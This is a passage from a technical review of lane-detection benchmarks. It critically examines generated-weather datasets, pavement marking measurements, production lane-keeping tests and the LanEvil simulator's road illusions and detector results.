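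The detector that Zhang, Ma and colleagues designed for fog reached an F1 of 95.04 on FoggyLane, 79.85 on FoggyCULane and 96.95 on FoggyTusimple, the best result on each. It has three parts designed for fog: one relates distant regions of the image to each other, one relates the lane lines to each other, and one trains the network to recover edges that the fog has blurred. In a smaller version of the detector, the three parts together raised F1 on FoggyLane from 90.36 to 92.34, a gain of 1.98 points. Moving to the larger version added another 2.70 points, so increasing the network's size helped more than adding the three parts.

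Some of the other detectors' scores are unreliable. On FoggyCULane, SCNN and LaneATT R34 have identical results in seven of nine categories, including 1,344 false lines each at crossroads. Two such different detectors would not match this closely by chance, so this is probably a copying error.

### Learning the weather or learning the generator

An F1 of 95 in fog is higher than any detector in the previous section reached on CULane's normal images. FoggyLane is evidently an easy test, though its photographs are real. The images come from a few drives and two videos, and Zhang, Ma and colleagues split them so that each part has the same mix of scene types. Unless they also kept all the images from each drive in the same part, a detector could be trained on one frame and tested on a nearly identical one.

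HG-Lane may have a similar problem. CULane sorts only its test images into categories, and about 9,610 of them are in the "normal" category, so sampling 5,000 at regular intervals would take roughly every second one. Training and test images would then show the same streets.

When the same program generates both the training and the test images, there is a further risk that a detector learns to undo that program's particular changes. Computed fog makes this easy because it follows one formula everywhere. After training on such fog, CLRNet's total F1 is only 1.4 points lower on FoggyCULane than on CULane, and LaneATT R18's is only 0.8 points lower. Real fog can drift in patches and glow around headlights, and it often comes with a wet road and drops on the windshield. Training on FoggyCULane and testing on FoggyLane would show how much these differences matter, but Zhang, Ma and colleagues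 treat the datasets as separate tests.

HG-Lane's control map forces the outlines of the lane markings into every image, so snow tends to fall around the markings rather than on them, which shows that the images are generated. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that preserving the labels may introduce a "location bias". They also suggest generating several versions of an image and choosing among them by F1 as well as by realism. That is sensible for training data, but in a test set it would remove the images in which a detector fails.

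HG-Lane's generated darkness is probably too mild as well. After mixed training, CLRNet scores about the same on the night images (91.59) as on the normal ones (91.64). On CULane's real night images, even the best detectors score more than 15 points lower than on its normal images, though harder streets may explain part of that gap.

Results differ when snow hides the lines. For *SnowyLane*, Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues (2025) simulated 80,000 images of German country roads in summer and with three amounts of snow. The heaviest snow hides both the markings and the asphalt. They trained three detectors on summer images only and measured accuracy with a strict limit of 5 pixels.

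| Detector | Summer | Low snow | High snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| RESA | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| UltraFast | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

UltraFast can't have seen the lines under the snow, even though its results look robust. Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues explain that all their roads have two lanes of a fixed width, a layout the detector learned from summer images and kept predicting under snow. On a three-lane road, this would produce errors. Training on snowy images raised SCNN's score to between 0.75 and 0.85 in high snow, again with no paint visible. A detector can legitimately use snowbanks and the shape of the road as clues, but a high score in a simulator with one type of road doesn't show whether it used them or memorized the layout.

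Accuracy in the same experiment depended heavily on the scoring rule. After winter training, SCNN's accuracy in low snow was 0.92 when the researchers measured it in the image, but no higher than 0.06 when they measured the lines' positions on the road with a limit of 10 centimeters.

### Results on real weather photographs

To test their training images under real conditions, Zhao and colleagues collected and labeled 200 photographs each of snow, rain, fog, night and dusk. On these photographs, they compared CLRNet trained on HG-Lane with CLRNet trained on the same number of original CULane images. The last column repeats the scores on generated test images.

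| Condition | CULane training, real photos | HG-Lane training, real photos | HG-Lane training, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 35.41 | 55.65 | 84.88 |
| Rain | 74.78 | 77.58 | 85.30 |
| Fog | 50.00 | 65.57 | 85.38 |
| Night | 22.47 | 60.02 | 91.59 |
| Dusk | 20.77 | 69.31 | 91.99 |
| Overall F1 | 53.03 | 68.54 | 88.49 |
| Overall F1 at IoU 0.75 | 21.62 | 27.48 | 72.79 |

Training on the generated images clearly helped CLRNet in real weather, raising F1 by 15.51 points overall and by far more at night and dusk. The gain in rain, 2.8 points on 200 images, could be noise. But scores on generated images overstate performance on real ones, by 20 points at the usual threshold and by 45 at the stricter one. The larger gap at the stricter threshold shows that CLRNet learned to find real lines in bad weather much better than it learned to place them precisely.

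The weather may not be the only reason for this gap. The real photographs probably show other roads through other cameras, and nobody can tell how much that lowers the scores without clear-weather photographs from the same source. The dusk results suggest that it lowers them a lot. CLRNet trained on 24,000 normal images scored 75.62 on generated dusk, while the CULane-trained version scored 20.77 on real dusk. That is well below its score in real fog, and fading light alone is unlikely to explain a score that low.

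Removing the weather from the image before detection hardly helped. Two programs for removing snow gave F1 scores of 35.21 and 37.21, compared with 35.41 without them, and two for rain changed the score by less than 0.1 points. Fog removal raised the score by at most 3.2 points. According to the *HG-Lane* supplement, these programs erase some of the streaks and flakes but leave the rest of the scene looking like bad weather. They also take 5 to 10 milliseconds per image, whereas better training adds no running time.

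Gains are usually smaller when the training set already contains some images of the difficult condition. The detector in *Lane Detection Based on CycleGAN and Feature Fusion in Challenging Scenes* (2025) receives both day-like and night-like features of every image from a CycleGAN. It improved F1 on a public lane dataset by 1% to 3.3%. According to the paper, simply adding generated night images to the training data has limited effect.

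### Estimating a score without labels

A carmaker's test vehicles record far more bad weather than anyone can label. In *LanePerf*, Wu, Slieter and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate a detector's F1 on such recordings directly. The simplest method is to average the detector's confidence scores. But when a car turns at a junction and no lines are in view, a detector that correctly reports nothing has no scores to average, so the estimate is zero.

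LanePerf adds a second, small network that predicts the detector's F1 score, between 0 and 1. The network processes the detector's internal description of each detected line and averages the results, or uses a learned placeholder if there are no lines. It combines this with a general description of the image, including weather and surroundings, from CLIP, a large pretrained image network. Wu and colleagues train the small network on labeled clips from familiar conditions and then apply it to unfamiliar ones.

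The researchers tested LanePerf with CLRNet on OpenLane, in clips of about 200 frames. LanePerf's estimates were off by 0.117 on average, compared with 0.130 for average confidence. Its error was 0.108 across the four unfamiliar kinds of weather, and was lowest in fog, at 0.087. At night, average confidence did slightly better, with an error of 0.098 compared with LanePerf's 0.113.

These errors are about as large as the effects one would want to measure, or larger. CLRNet trained on clear-weather images had a true F1 of 0.61 in clear weather, 0.47 in rain and 0.63 in fog. Trained on daytime images, it scored 0.63 by day and 0.61 at night. Only the drop in rain exceeds LanePerf's typical error for a clip. Averaging over many clips would help if the errors cancel out, but not if LanePerf consistently overestimates F1 in rain.

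CLRNet's true score was not measurably lower in OpenLane's real fog, but HG-Lane's generated fog lowered the same detector's score by more than 24 points before it had trained on such images. OpenLane's fog may be thin, or its foggy roads may be easy. A score in fog means little without some measure of the fog's density. The night result also seems inconsistent with the large drop that Lv and colleagues' detector showed on OpenLane's night images.

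LanePerf ranks clips better than it scores them. The rank correlation between its estimates and the true scores was 0.727 on average and 0.764 for weather, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A development team could therefore use it to pick the recordings on which the detector probably does worst and label those first. Wu and colleagues tried it only with CLRNet. Because LanePerf relies on the detector's internal descriptions, it would have to be retrained on labeled clips for a different detector.

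## Worn paint and wet roads measured with production driver-assistance cameras

CULane's "no line" subset records that no line is visible in an image, but not how worn the paint is, which road agencies need to know to decide when to repaint. Their engineers measure the paint with instruments, and some have also tested production cars and cameras on markings they had measured.

### Retroreflectivity and contrast

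At night, a lane line is visible mainly because it reflects headlight light back toward the car. Manufacturers embed glass or ceramic beads in the marking to do this. Retroreflectivity, or R<sub>L</sub>, is the brightness of the line as the driver sees it divided by the amount of light falling on it, measured in millicandelas per square meter per lux (mcd/m²/lx). Survey vehicles can measure it at highway speed, according to Florida's transportation department (FDOT).

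The daytime counterpart, Qd, uses the same unit but describes how brightly the line reflects diffuse daylight. *Machine detectability of road markings analysed with classical image processing techniques* (Biermeier, Kemper and colleagues, 2025) notes that Qd can't be measured from a moving vehicle, so someone has to stand on the road with an instrument.

A bright line is still hard to find on bright pavement, so engineers also calculate contrast. They use at least three formulas:

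contrast ratio = marking / pavement

Weber contrast = (marking − pavement) / pavement

Michelson contrast = (marking − pavement) / (marking + pavement)

If a line has a Qd of 150 and the asphalt beside it has a Qd of 60, the contrast ratio is 150/60 = 2.5, the Weber contrast is 90/60 = 1.5, and the Michelson contrast is 90/210 = 0.43. All three values describe the same line, so a minimum contrast can't be interpreted without knowing which formula it uses.

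### How worn a line can be

*Assessing Pavement Markings for Automated Vehicle Readiness* (Pike, Shirinzad and colleagues, 2024), written for the Minnesota Department of Transportation, reviews earlier tests. The best known is a study for the US National Cooperative Highway Research Program (NCHRP), which varied the markings, speed, lighting and road wetness. In most cases, a contrast of 2.5 or more was enough for reliable detection. Sun glare reduced the camera system's confidence more than anything else.

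Lundkvist and Fors tested lane departure warning, which alerts a driver who is drifting out of the lane. On primary roads, it worked 99% of the time by day and by night. The figure fell to 92% on rainy nights and to 50% when the car faced a very low sun.

The review also cites minimum values from Carlson and Poorsartep, from Kandarpa and colleagues, and from EuroRAP, a European program that rates road safety. The next table compares them. Carlson and Poorsartep's contrast value comes from *Inadequate contrast ratio of road markings as an indicator for ADAS failure* (Certad, Olaverri-Monreal and colleagues, 2024).

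| Source | R<sub>L</sub>, dry | R<sub>L</sub>, wet | Daylight or contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lundkvist and Fors | 70 | 20 | Qd of 85, and 5 above the pavement |
| EuroRAP | 150 | 35 | – |
| Carlson and Poorsartep | 100, but not always reliable | – | Weber contrast above 2.0 |
| NCHRP study | – | – | Contrast of 2.5 |
| Kandarpa and colleagues | – | – | Contrast ratio of 3:1 |

Two of these are closer than they look, since a Weber contrast of 2.0 equals a contrast ratio of 3:1. Lundkvist and Fors's daylight rule is much more lenient on pale pavement. A line with a Qd of 85 on concrete with a Qd of 80 would pass, although its contrast ratio is only 1.06. On asphalt with a Qd of 34, the same line would have a ratio of 2.5.

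The minimum for retroreflectivity is also uncertain. Carlson and Poorsartep's camera did best on center lines with retroreflectivity between 50 and 225, and worst on markings between 50 and 75. The second range lies within the first, so retroreflectivity alone couldn't predict whether the camera would detect a line.

For their own tests, Pike and colleagues used a Mobileye 8 EyeQ4, a version of what was then the most common driver-assistance camera in new cars. Unlike the version in a normal car, it output a confidence level for each line and how far ahead it could follow the line. They took it to 37 sites around Minneapolis by day and by night, along with four cars from model year 2022: a Ford Explorer, a Tesla Model Y, a Toyota RAV4 and a Toyota 4Runner.

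At night, the Mobileye camera followed lines farther when the lines looked brighter in the images. The systems sometimes lost markings that were in poor condition, day and night. But most of the bad steering happened at ramps and turn lanes, where the edge line moves away from the lane or stops. Several times a car drifted toward the opening or drove into it.

The evidence on line width is mixed. An earlier closed-course study found that 6-inch lines helped somewhat in poor visibility. Pike and colleagues ran lane-detection software on images recorded on a closed course, where 6-inch lines did about as well as 4-inch lines at night and worse by day. On the road, the Mobileye camera followed both widths about equally far. Pike and colleagues still recommend 6 inches as the normal width, though their own results hardly support it. Austroads' *Implications of Pavement Markings for Machine Vision*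 (2020), a study for the road agencies of Australia and New Zealand, found that line width did affect detection.

Biermeier and colleagues avoided commercial cameras because these don't show which image features they use. Instead, they photographed nine 100-meter stretches of a German motorway and calculated how strongly the lines stood out in each image. Retroreflectivity predicted this well at night, but Qd didn't predict it by day, perhaps partly because the pavement's own Qd varied widely from place to place while its retroreflectivity hardly changed. Agencies can easily collect retroreflectivity measurements, which are useful for night conditions, but they have no equally good measurement for daytime.

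### Wet roads and wet windshields

A flat line returns less light to the car when it is wet. Structured lines have a rough surface that lets water drain away. Certad and colleagues compared flat and structured lines on a test track in Austria, using a rain simulator that produced 35 millimeters per hour. Generated rain, such as HG-Lane's, has no corresponding rainfall rate. Their lane detector was open-source software rather than a production system. They calculated Michelson contrast from the detector's video images, so the values describe the line as processed by the camera, not the paint itself.

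| Condition | Contrast, flat | Contrast, structured | Detection probability, flat | Detection probability, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night, dry | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Dusk, dry, glare | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Day, rain | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Dusk, rain, glare | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Night, wet, glare | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

The software detected structured lines much better than flat lines on a wet road at night and somewhat better in daytime rain. With rain and glare at dusk, it missed most of the structured lines and did worse on them than on flat lines.

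Certad and colleagues found no minimum contrast for detection. In the daytime test, the contrast of the structured lines fell from 0.19 on the dry approach to 0.09 in the rain, yet detection probability rose from 0.76 to 0.81. They explain that the software also relies on edges and other features of the road. Across the five conditions in the table, the correlation between contrast and detection was 0.85 for flat lines and 0.42 for structured ones. With only five data points, neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level.

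The researchers also recommend making structured markings mandatory. Two of the four work for M. Swarovski, which makes glass beads for road markings, so it would help if a road agency repeated the test.

*Effects of the Wet Retroreflectivity and Luminance of Pavement Markings* (Pike, Clear and colleagues, 2019) tested lane departure warning at night in continuous rain. Detection depended on the combination of a line's wet retroreflectivity and its luminance coefficient under diffuse illumination (Qd). Dry retroreflectivity may therefore not predict well whether a camera will detect the line in rain.

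The most widely reported rain test comes from AAA, the American motoring organization. AAA's *Rained Out* reports that cars with lane keeping assistance left their lane 69% of the time in simulated moderate to heavy rain on a closed course. A water tank in the cargo area fed a nozzle above the windshield, which sprayed the whole windshield (ABC News, 2021). The test shows how well the camera works through water on the glass but not how well it detects wet paint, and real rain involves both.

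US government tests in bad weather in March 2018 and January 2019 gave a more favorable result. Cars that steer and control their speed under the driver's supervision could still detect the lane lines in most cases, despite rain and water on the pavement (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2022).

The two results don't necessarily conflict. AAA counted cars leaving the lane, while the government researchers checked whether the cars detected the lines, and a car can detect a line and still cross it. The amount of water in front of the camera may also have differed. The 69% is best treated as evidence that heavy rain on the windshield can disrupt lane keeping, not as an estimate of how often lane keeping fails on wet roads. Both tests are several years old.

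### Newer cars on faded lines

*OpenLKA* (2025) is a public dataset of 389.1 hours of driving on ordinary roads in 62 production car models. A device behind the windshield records the data that the car's own computers exchange, while OpenPilot's lane detector runs on the same roads for comparison.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, used these recordings to study failures. They selected drives in which lane keeping switched off or the car strayed more than 0.25 meters from the lane center. Faded lines, low contrast and sharp curves were the most important factors in these failures. On straight roads with clear markings, the cars stayed within 0.2 meters of the center.

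In one recording, a car on pale pavement with white lines drifted 0.4 meters to the right and then 0.8 meters to the left as a large truck was passing on that side, and the driver took over. By Sato and Chen's figures, a drift of 0.8 meters is enough to touch the line in a 3.6-meter lane.

On a sharp left-hand curve, a Hyundai Ioniq 5 drifted 1.2 meters to the right. Wang and colleagues attribute this to limits on how hard or how fast the system may turn the wheel, which a better lane detector wouldn't change.

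A driver sees only whether the dashboard shows the lane as detected, not what the camera detects. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, checked this display in 39,800 seconds of difficult driving from the same dataset, covering 13 models from three manufacturers. The first two columns of figures below show how often the display read "not detected" on clear and on faded lines, adjusted for other driving conditions.

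| Make | Clear lines | Faded lines | Degraded seconds shown as "not detected" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota and Lexus (8 models) | 31% | 21% | 46% |
| Hyundai (4 models) | 14% | 23% | 44% |
| Honda (1 model) | 5% | 9% | 79% |

The Hyundai and Honda displays read "not detected" more of the time on faded lines than on clear ones, as one would expect, but the Toyota display did so less of the time. Yang and colleagues found that the Toyota display switched to "not detected" about as often on faded lines as on clear ones but appeared to switch back sooner.

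The last column relies on an estimate because nobody had labeled, second by second, whether the lines were hard to detect. Yang and colleagues instead combined three imperfect signals: the dashboard display, OpenPilot's confidence and how hard the driver turned the wheel. They used a statistical model to estimate, from how often these signals agreed, that detection conditions were degraded in 13% of all seconds. Across all makes, the display showed "not detected" in only 47% of those seconds.

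This 47% isn't a detection rate for worn paint. The model's estimate closely follows OpenPilot's confidence, so "degraded" largely means that OpenPilot was unsure, often for reasons other than worn paint. Yang and colleagues looked at the seconds in which the display read "detected" while OpenPilot's confidence was low. The driver was already steering in 78% of them, mostly through sharp turns at low speed. Of the 500 seconds without driver steering, 187 had clear markings.

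Those 500 seconds matter most for safety. Over the next three seconds, the car's position in the lane had a median standard deviation of 12.2 centimeters, compared with 4.2 centimeters when OpenPilot was also confident. After adjustment for speed, curves and car model, the variation was still about 60% larger. Some of that difference could be measurement error, because the positions also come from OpenPilot, whose readings are noisier when its confidence is low.

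The newer recordings add little evidence about rain. The display read "not detected" more often on wet roads (odds ratio 2.63), but the 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 10.34 is also compatible with no effect. The Honda recordings contain no wet roads.

### Physical units, but closed systems

A road agency can act on a minimum of 150 mcd/m²/lx from field and track tests, but not on an image benchmark's F1 of 55 in images without visible lines. Tests with a complete car also include the steering and the warning to the driver, which image benchmarks leave out.

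But production detectors are closed, so nobody outside the manufacturer can run one on CULane, retrain it or find out why it missed a line. This leaves no direct way to convert a detection rate from a test track into an F1 score. Some of the samples are also small. Pike and colleagues had one Mobileye camera and four cars, and Certad and colleagues had one detector and five conditions. OpenLKA has far more cars and hours, but its labels for faded or low-contrast lines come from a vision-language model applied to the video, not from instruments on the road.

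Most deceptive road features are accidental. At large intersections in Minnesota, dotted lines guide turning traffic across the path of cars going straight. When these lines ran nearly parallel to the lane, the test cars could mistake them for lane lines and try to follow them. For the same reason, an association of car manufacturers asked in 2018 for fewer tar lines and concrete joints running parallel to the lane. U.S. Department of Transportation (2024) lists lane markings with brake marks among the scenarios in a series of road tests. Researchers need paired images to measure how often such features mislead a detector, and these are easier to make with simulated cracks and repairs than on a public highway.

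## How LanEvil builds deceptive road scenes in a simulator

*LanEvil* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to make paired images of roads with and without deceptive features. LanEvil++, an extension from July 2026, has the same scenes and images, so the two are one benchmark for lane detectors. The extension tests two more detectors and adds video clips and questions for driving vision-language models.

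### Changing one part of a scene

The scene model has three parts: static facilities S, such as the road surface and barriers; moving objects X, such as cars and pedestrians; and conditions C, meaning light and weather. The simulator renders an image I from them:

I = R(⟨S, X⟩, C)

R is the projection of the three-dimensional scene onto the flat camera image. To create an illusion, Zhang and colleagues change one part of the scene and render it again. They can add a crack to the road surface, put a cyclist on the road or move the sun. The benchmark has 14 types of illusion in four groups. The last column of the table is an interpretation of their descriptions.

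| Group | Types | Part changed | Main effect on lane lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | Crack, repair, tire marks, guard rail | Static facilities | Imitates them |
| Traffic obstruction | Pedestrian, vehicle, bicycle | Moving objects | Hides them |
| Shadow | Streetlight, fence, rail, wire | Conditions | Imitates them |
| Reflection | Sunlight, streetlight, vehicle | Conditions | Mostly hides them |

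Some of the names are confusing. The guard rail in the first group is an ordinary, undamaged barrier that a detector may report as a lane line. In the shadow group, "rail" means the pattern of light and shade that a railing casts on the road. Vehicle reflection is glare from the surface of other vehicles, and Zhang and colleagues say it mainly makes the vehicles ahead harder to see.

### How a railing or a pair of wires draws a bright line

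When the sun shines across the road, the horizontal bars of a railing cast shadows on the asphalt with strips of sunlight between them. The bars run along the road, so the sunlit strips do too, and next to the shadows they can look like white paint.

The height of the sun determines where the strip falls and how wide it is. If the sun is at elevation e and shines straight across the road, a bar at height h casts its shadow at a distance of h / tan(e) from the railing. For thin bars at heights h₁ and h₂, this gives:

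width of the bright strip = (h₂ − h₁) / tan(e)

With bars at 0.9 and 1.0 meters and the sun at 45 degrees, the strip is 10 centimeters wide, about the same as a 4-inch lane line, and roughly one meter from the railing. With the sun at 20 degrees, it is 27 centimeters wide and more than 2.4 meters away. The same railing can therefore cast a convincing lane line at one time of day and a broad band at another. LanEvil's shadow scenes vary both the brightness and the angle of the light.

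Two parallel power lines have a similar effect. A detector may mistake the shadow of either wire, or the lit strip between the shadows, for a lane line. Real wires are probably less deceptive than railings, because the sun is about half a degree wide and blurs the shadows of objects high above the road. A cable 2 centimeters thick casts a full shadow only within about 2 meters of itself. From 8 meters up, it dims the sunlight on the road by about a third at most. A simulator that treated the sun as a point would make these shadows too dark and sharp.

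### 94 scenes and 50,292 test images

Zhang and colleagues modeled their roads on real ones, added illusions and traffic, and sent a virtual car along a fixed route. A camera at the front of the car, with a 90-degree field of view, recorded images of 1280 by 720 pixels. The 94 basic scenes include junctions, hills and sharp turns, with nine types of lane marking and 12 weather settings. Other researchers can edit the scenes or connect a driving system to them, but they have to request the LanEvil++ data by email.

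Each type of illusion has five severity levels, which can stand for stronger light, more coverage or a more complex pattern.

The training set has 40,000 images without added illusions, so a detector trained on it first meets the illusions in the test. The test set has 50,292 images:

| Group | Original images | Disturbed images | Share of all disturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | 2,600 | 2,600 | 7% |
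| Traffic obstruction | 5,000 | 10,000 | 28% |
| Shadow | 2,051 | 6,441 | 18% |
| Reflection | 4,600 | 17,000 | 47% |
| Total | 14,251 | 36,041 | 100% |

These images come from far fewer videos. LanEvil++ takes three short clips from each scene video and has 465 original and 1,131 disturbed clips, which implies 155 original and 377 disturbed videos. If the test images come from the same videos, each video averaged about 95 images, and consecutive images look much alike. At that rate, the 2,600 disturbed images of road damage would come from fewer than 30 videos, spread over four types of illusion and five severity levels, so a result for severe tire marks, for example, may depend on one or two roads.

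The group also has equal numbers of original and disturbed images, so each original drive probably has only one disturbed version. If so, comparing a mild crack with a severe one may also mean comparing two different roads.

Annotators labeled the lane lines by hand. Two groups labeled each image, and a third reviewed the average of their results. The labels use TuSimple's format, according to LanEvil's *Detailed explanation of the dataset*. Hand labeling is a surprising choice, since a simulator already has the position of every line it draws. Gebele, Stuhr and Haselberger (2022) labeled the CARLA images in *CARLANE* automatically. If LanEvil's annotators placed a line slightly differently in the original and disturbed versions of a scene, some of the difference in score comes from the labels.

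The pairs also differ in how much changes between the two images. Adding a tire mark changes nothing else in the scene. For traffic obstruction, the original road has no traffic, so the test compares an empty road with an occupied one. Some reflections require a wet road, which changes how all the asphalt looks and makes the disturbance partly a natural corruption.

### Hiding a line and imitating one

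LanEvil counts both a tire mark and a pedestrian standing on a lane line as environmental illusions. Only the tire mark is an illusion in the everyday sense, because it can imitate a lane line, while the pedestrian just covers one.

Traffic obstruction and reflection, the two groups that mostly hide lines, make up 75% of the disturbed images. (Streetlight reflections can also resemble lines, since Zhang and colleagues made them white and yellow, the usual colors of lane markings.) An average over all disturbed images therefore depends more on how well detectors cope with hidden lines than on how easily something resembling a lane line fools them.

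Road damage is the smallest group, even though LanEvil adds the most to earlier datasets there. Zhang and colleagues compared LanEvil with eight other datasets and found that only VIL-100 covers road damage, and only partly. All eight include at least some traffic that covers lane lines.

### Crash records, owner's manuals and worn paint

LanEvil++ gives a new reason for the choice of categories. Zhang and colleagues looked at which visual hazards appear in American and British crash databases, how often these hazards occur in three sets of real road images, and how often lane perception failed in OpenPilot's driving logs. They ranked the categories by a "danger level" that combines these results. The 14 types are the same as in 2024, so the ranking may only have justified an existing list.

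The crash databases are the weakest part of this evidence. Zhang and colleagues write that both countries' records list shadows, dazzling reflections and obstructed views as "causal factors". But in the British system, police officers choose up to six factors they think may have contributed to the collision, rather than recording its causes, according to the Department for Transport's *Contributory factors in fatal collisions*. One of the American databases covers only crashes in which someone died within 30 days, according to NHTSA's *Fatality Analysis Reporting System Analytical User's Manual, 1975-2023* (2025).

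More importantly, these records mostly cover human drivers. Low sun can blind both a person and a camera, but few people would mistake a fence's shadow for a lane line. Even if cameras often made that mistake, these records would hardly show it.

Owner's manuals are more relevant because they describe the limits of lane cameras. Honda's *Road Departure Mitigation System Limitations* lists guard-rail shadows parallel to the lane lines, guard rails that the system mistakes for lines, strong light reflected onto the road, and vehicles that hide the markings. Toyota warns of structures, patterns and shadows that resemble lane lines. The manuals don't include how often each problem occurs, and carmakers have good reason to list even rare ones, but they show that manufacturers expect several of LanEvil's illusions to affect real cars.

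The manuals also list worn paint, which isn't among LanEvil's 14 types. Toyota mentions unclear lane lines, and Kia's *Limitations of Lane Keeping Assist* mentions indistinct or damaged markings. Honda also lists old markings that are still visible. LanEvil has no category for these either, though they may be the most convincing false lines because they are real lane paint in the wrong place.

LanEvil leaves out worn paint. That would make sense if it covered only features that imitate lane lines, but it also includes pedestrians and glare because they make the real lines harder to see, as worn paint does. Worn paint can be a serious hazard for a camera even if human drivers usually manage it. Faded lines were among the most important factors in the lane-keeping failures that Wang and colleagues studied in production cars. In Scotland in 2023, however, police linked inadequate or masked signs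 and road markings to only 5 serious injuries, compared with 101 for roads made slippery by weather, according to Transport Scotland's *Table S*.

### How natural the images look

To test how realistic their images were, Zhang and colleagues asked 100 people from their campus to rate how natural road images looked on a five-point scale. The participants saw 150 simulated and 150 real images for three seconds each. The simulated images averaged 3.89 and the real ones 3.98. In a later test with two driving vision-language models, the averages were 4.23 and 4.32.

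The simulated images look about as natural as real ones at a glance, but people may overlook small differences in texture or lighting that affect a lane detector. A single average can also hide a few types of illusion that look artificial.

As another check, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt four simulated routes on a tabletop and compared 50 images from matching positions. LaneATT's average accuracy was 71.1% in the simulator and 69.6% on the model, so the two versions were similarly difficult. However, the tabletop, with its overhead lamps and patches of textured material, is also an imitation of a road.

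The most direct evidence comes from real roads, where Zhang and colleagues repeatedly drove the same highways and city streets. They picked out 1,400 images that together cover all 14 types of illusion, plus normal images of corresponding scenes. LaneATT's accuracy fell more on these real illusions than on the simulated ones in every group, so the simulator probably doesn't exaggerate the problem. But the real illusion and normal images aren't exact pairs, because the weather and time of day could also differ, and the LaneATT version tested on them was trained on TuSimple rather than LanEvil.

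### How large the domain gap is

The domain gap is the performance a detector loses when it is trained on one kind of image and tested on another. Zhang and colleagues measured it in both directions with LaneATT R34 and three real datasets: TuSimple, CULane and LLAMAS. All values are F1 scores.

| Training | Test | TuSimple | CULane | LLAMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | Real images | 96.77 | 76.68 | 93.74 |
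| LanEvil | Real images | 91.56 | 69.32 | 89.15 |
| LanEvil, then 100 real images | Real images | 94.23 | 73.98 | 92.58 |
| Real images | LanEvil | 48.34 | 55.98 | 58.26 |
| Real images, then LanEvil | LanEvil | 62.92 | 68.41 | 66.95 |
| Real images, then LanEvil | Real images | 95.40 | 76.14 | 93.09 |

Zhang and colleagues call the gap between simulated and real images comparatively small, and the LanEvil++ paper describes it as a drop of 2–5%. The transfer results partly support this. LaneATT lost 4.6 to 7.4 points when trained on LanEvil instead of real images, and 100 real images were enough to recover more than half of the loss.

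In the other direction, the gap looks much larger. LaneATT trained on TuSimple scored 96.77 on TuSimple but only 48.34 on LanEvil. Zhang and colleagues cite the "minor performance reductions" in this experiment as evidence of a small gap, but the only small reductions, 0.5 to 1.4 points, are between the first and last rows of the table. They show that extra training on LanEvil barely hurt LaneATT on real roads, which doesn't mean that the two kinds of image are alike.

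The fall from 96.77 to 48.34 overstates the gap, though, because LanEvil's test set also has illusions and harder roads than TuSimple's highways. Even LaneATT R18 trained on LanEvil itself reached an F1 of only 53.80 on the original test images, where there was no illusion and no change from real to simulated images. Much of the low score must therefore come from LaneATT's trouble with LanEvil's roads. (The scenes aren't impossible, since three other detectors scored above 83 on the same originals.)

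Fine-tuning gives a better idea of the gap's size. Further training on LanEvil's illusion-free images raised F1 on its test set by 14.6 points for the TuSimple version, 12.4 for CULane and 8.7 for LLAMAS. Some of that gain may come from learning LanEvil's road layouts and camera position rather than its simulated look. But the gain is about as large as the average 10.49-point drop that Zhang and colleagues report for the illusions themselves, so the gap is probably not small.

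An independent test found a larger gap between simulated and real images than LanEvil did. Gebele and colleagues trained UltraFast R18 on 24,000 CARLA images and tested it on TuSimple. Its accuracy was 87.43%, compared with 94.97% after training on real images. The share of true lines it missed rose from 3.8% to 23.5%, and the share of its reported lines that were false rose from 18.1% to 34.2%. These rates correspond to a drop in F1 from about 88 to 71, more than three times LaneATT's 5.2-point loss on the same dataset. Both results can be right, because the detectors and the simulated images differ.

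This problem affects the comparison between original and disturbed images less, because the simulator renders both. If simulated asphalt lowers a detector's score equally on both, the difference between the scores is still valid. But the comparison can't correct for an unrealistic illusion. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that simulated illusions may differ from real ones in texture, scale and lighting. A simulated tire mark with the wrong texture, for example, could be easier or harder to tell from paint than a real one.

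## Which illusions hurt which detectors: the LanEvil results

Zhang and colleagues trained seven detectors on LanEvil's 40,000 illusion-free images and tested them on the original and disturbed versions of its scenes. Five come from the 2024 study, one per family: SCNN (segmentation), GANet (keypoint), LaneATT (anchor), UltraFast (row-wise) and BezierLaneNet (curve-fitting). The 2026 extension added Laneformer and CLRNet, two newer anchor detectors. All have an 18-layer ResNet backbone except SCNN, which uses the older VGG-16.

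Both scores follow TuSimple's rules, so a line counts toward F1 if more than 85% of its points are correct. LanEvil's F1 scores therefore aren't comparable with CULane's.

On average, the illusions lowered accuracy by 5.27 points and F1 by 10.49 points.

| Detector | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, disturbed | Drop | F1, original | F1, disturbed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 78.85 | 73.53 | 5.32 | 53.80 | 42.95 | 10.85 |
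| UltraFast | 69.90 | 65.45 | 4.44 | 31.65 | 23.57 | 8.08 |
| BezierLaneNet | 75.52 | 70.00 | 5.52 | 47.95 | 39.49 | 8.46 |
| GANet | 88.08 | 80.55 | 7.53 | 83.25 | 68.64 | 14.61 |
| SCNN | 69.36 | 65.31 | 4.05 | 49.19 | 37.71 | 11.49 |
| Laneformer | 89.98 | 84.69 | 5.29 | 86.11 | 75.68 | 10.43 |
| CLRNet | 88.21 | 83.49 | 4.72 | 83.40 | 73.89 | 9.51 |

For Laneformer and CLRNet, these averages are plain means of the four illusion groups. For the five older detectors, they are close to averages weighted by the number of images in each group, which give reflection almost half the weight. CLRNet's row also contains an error. Its four group scores on original images average 83.90, not 83.40, so its F1 drop should be 10.01.

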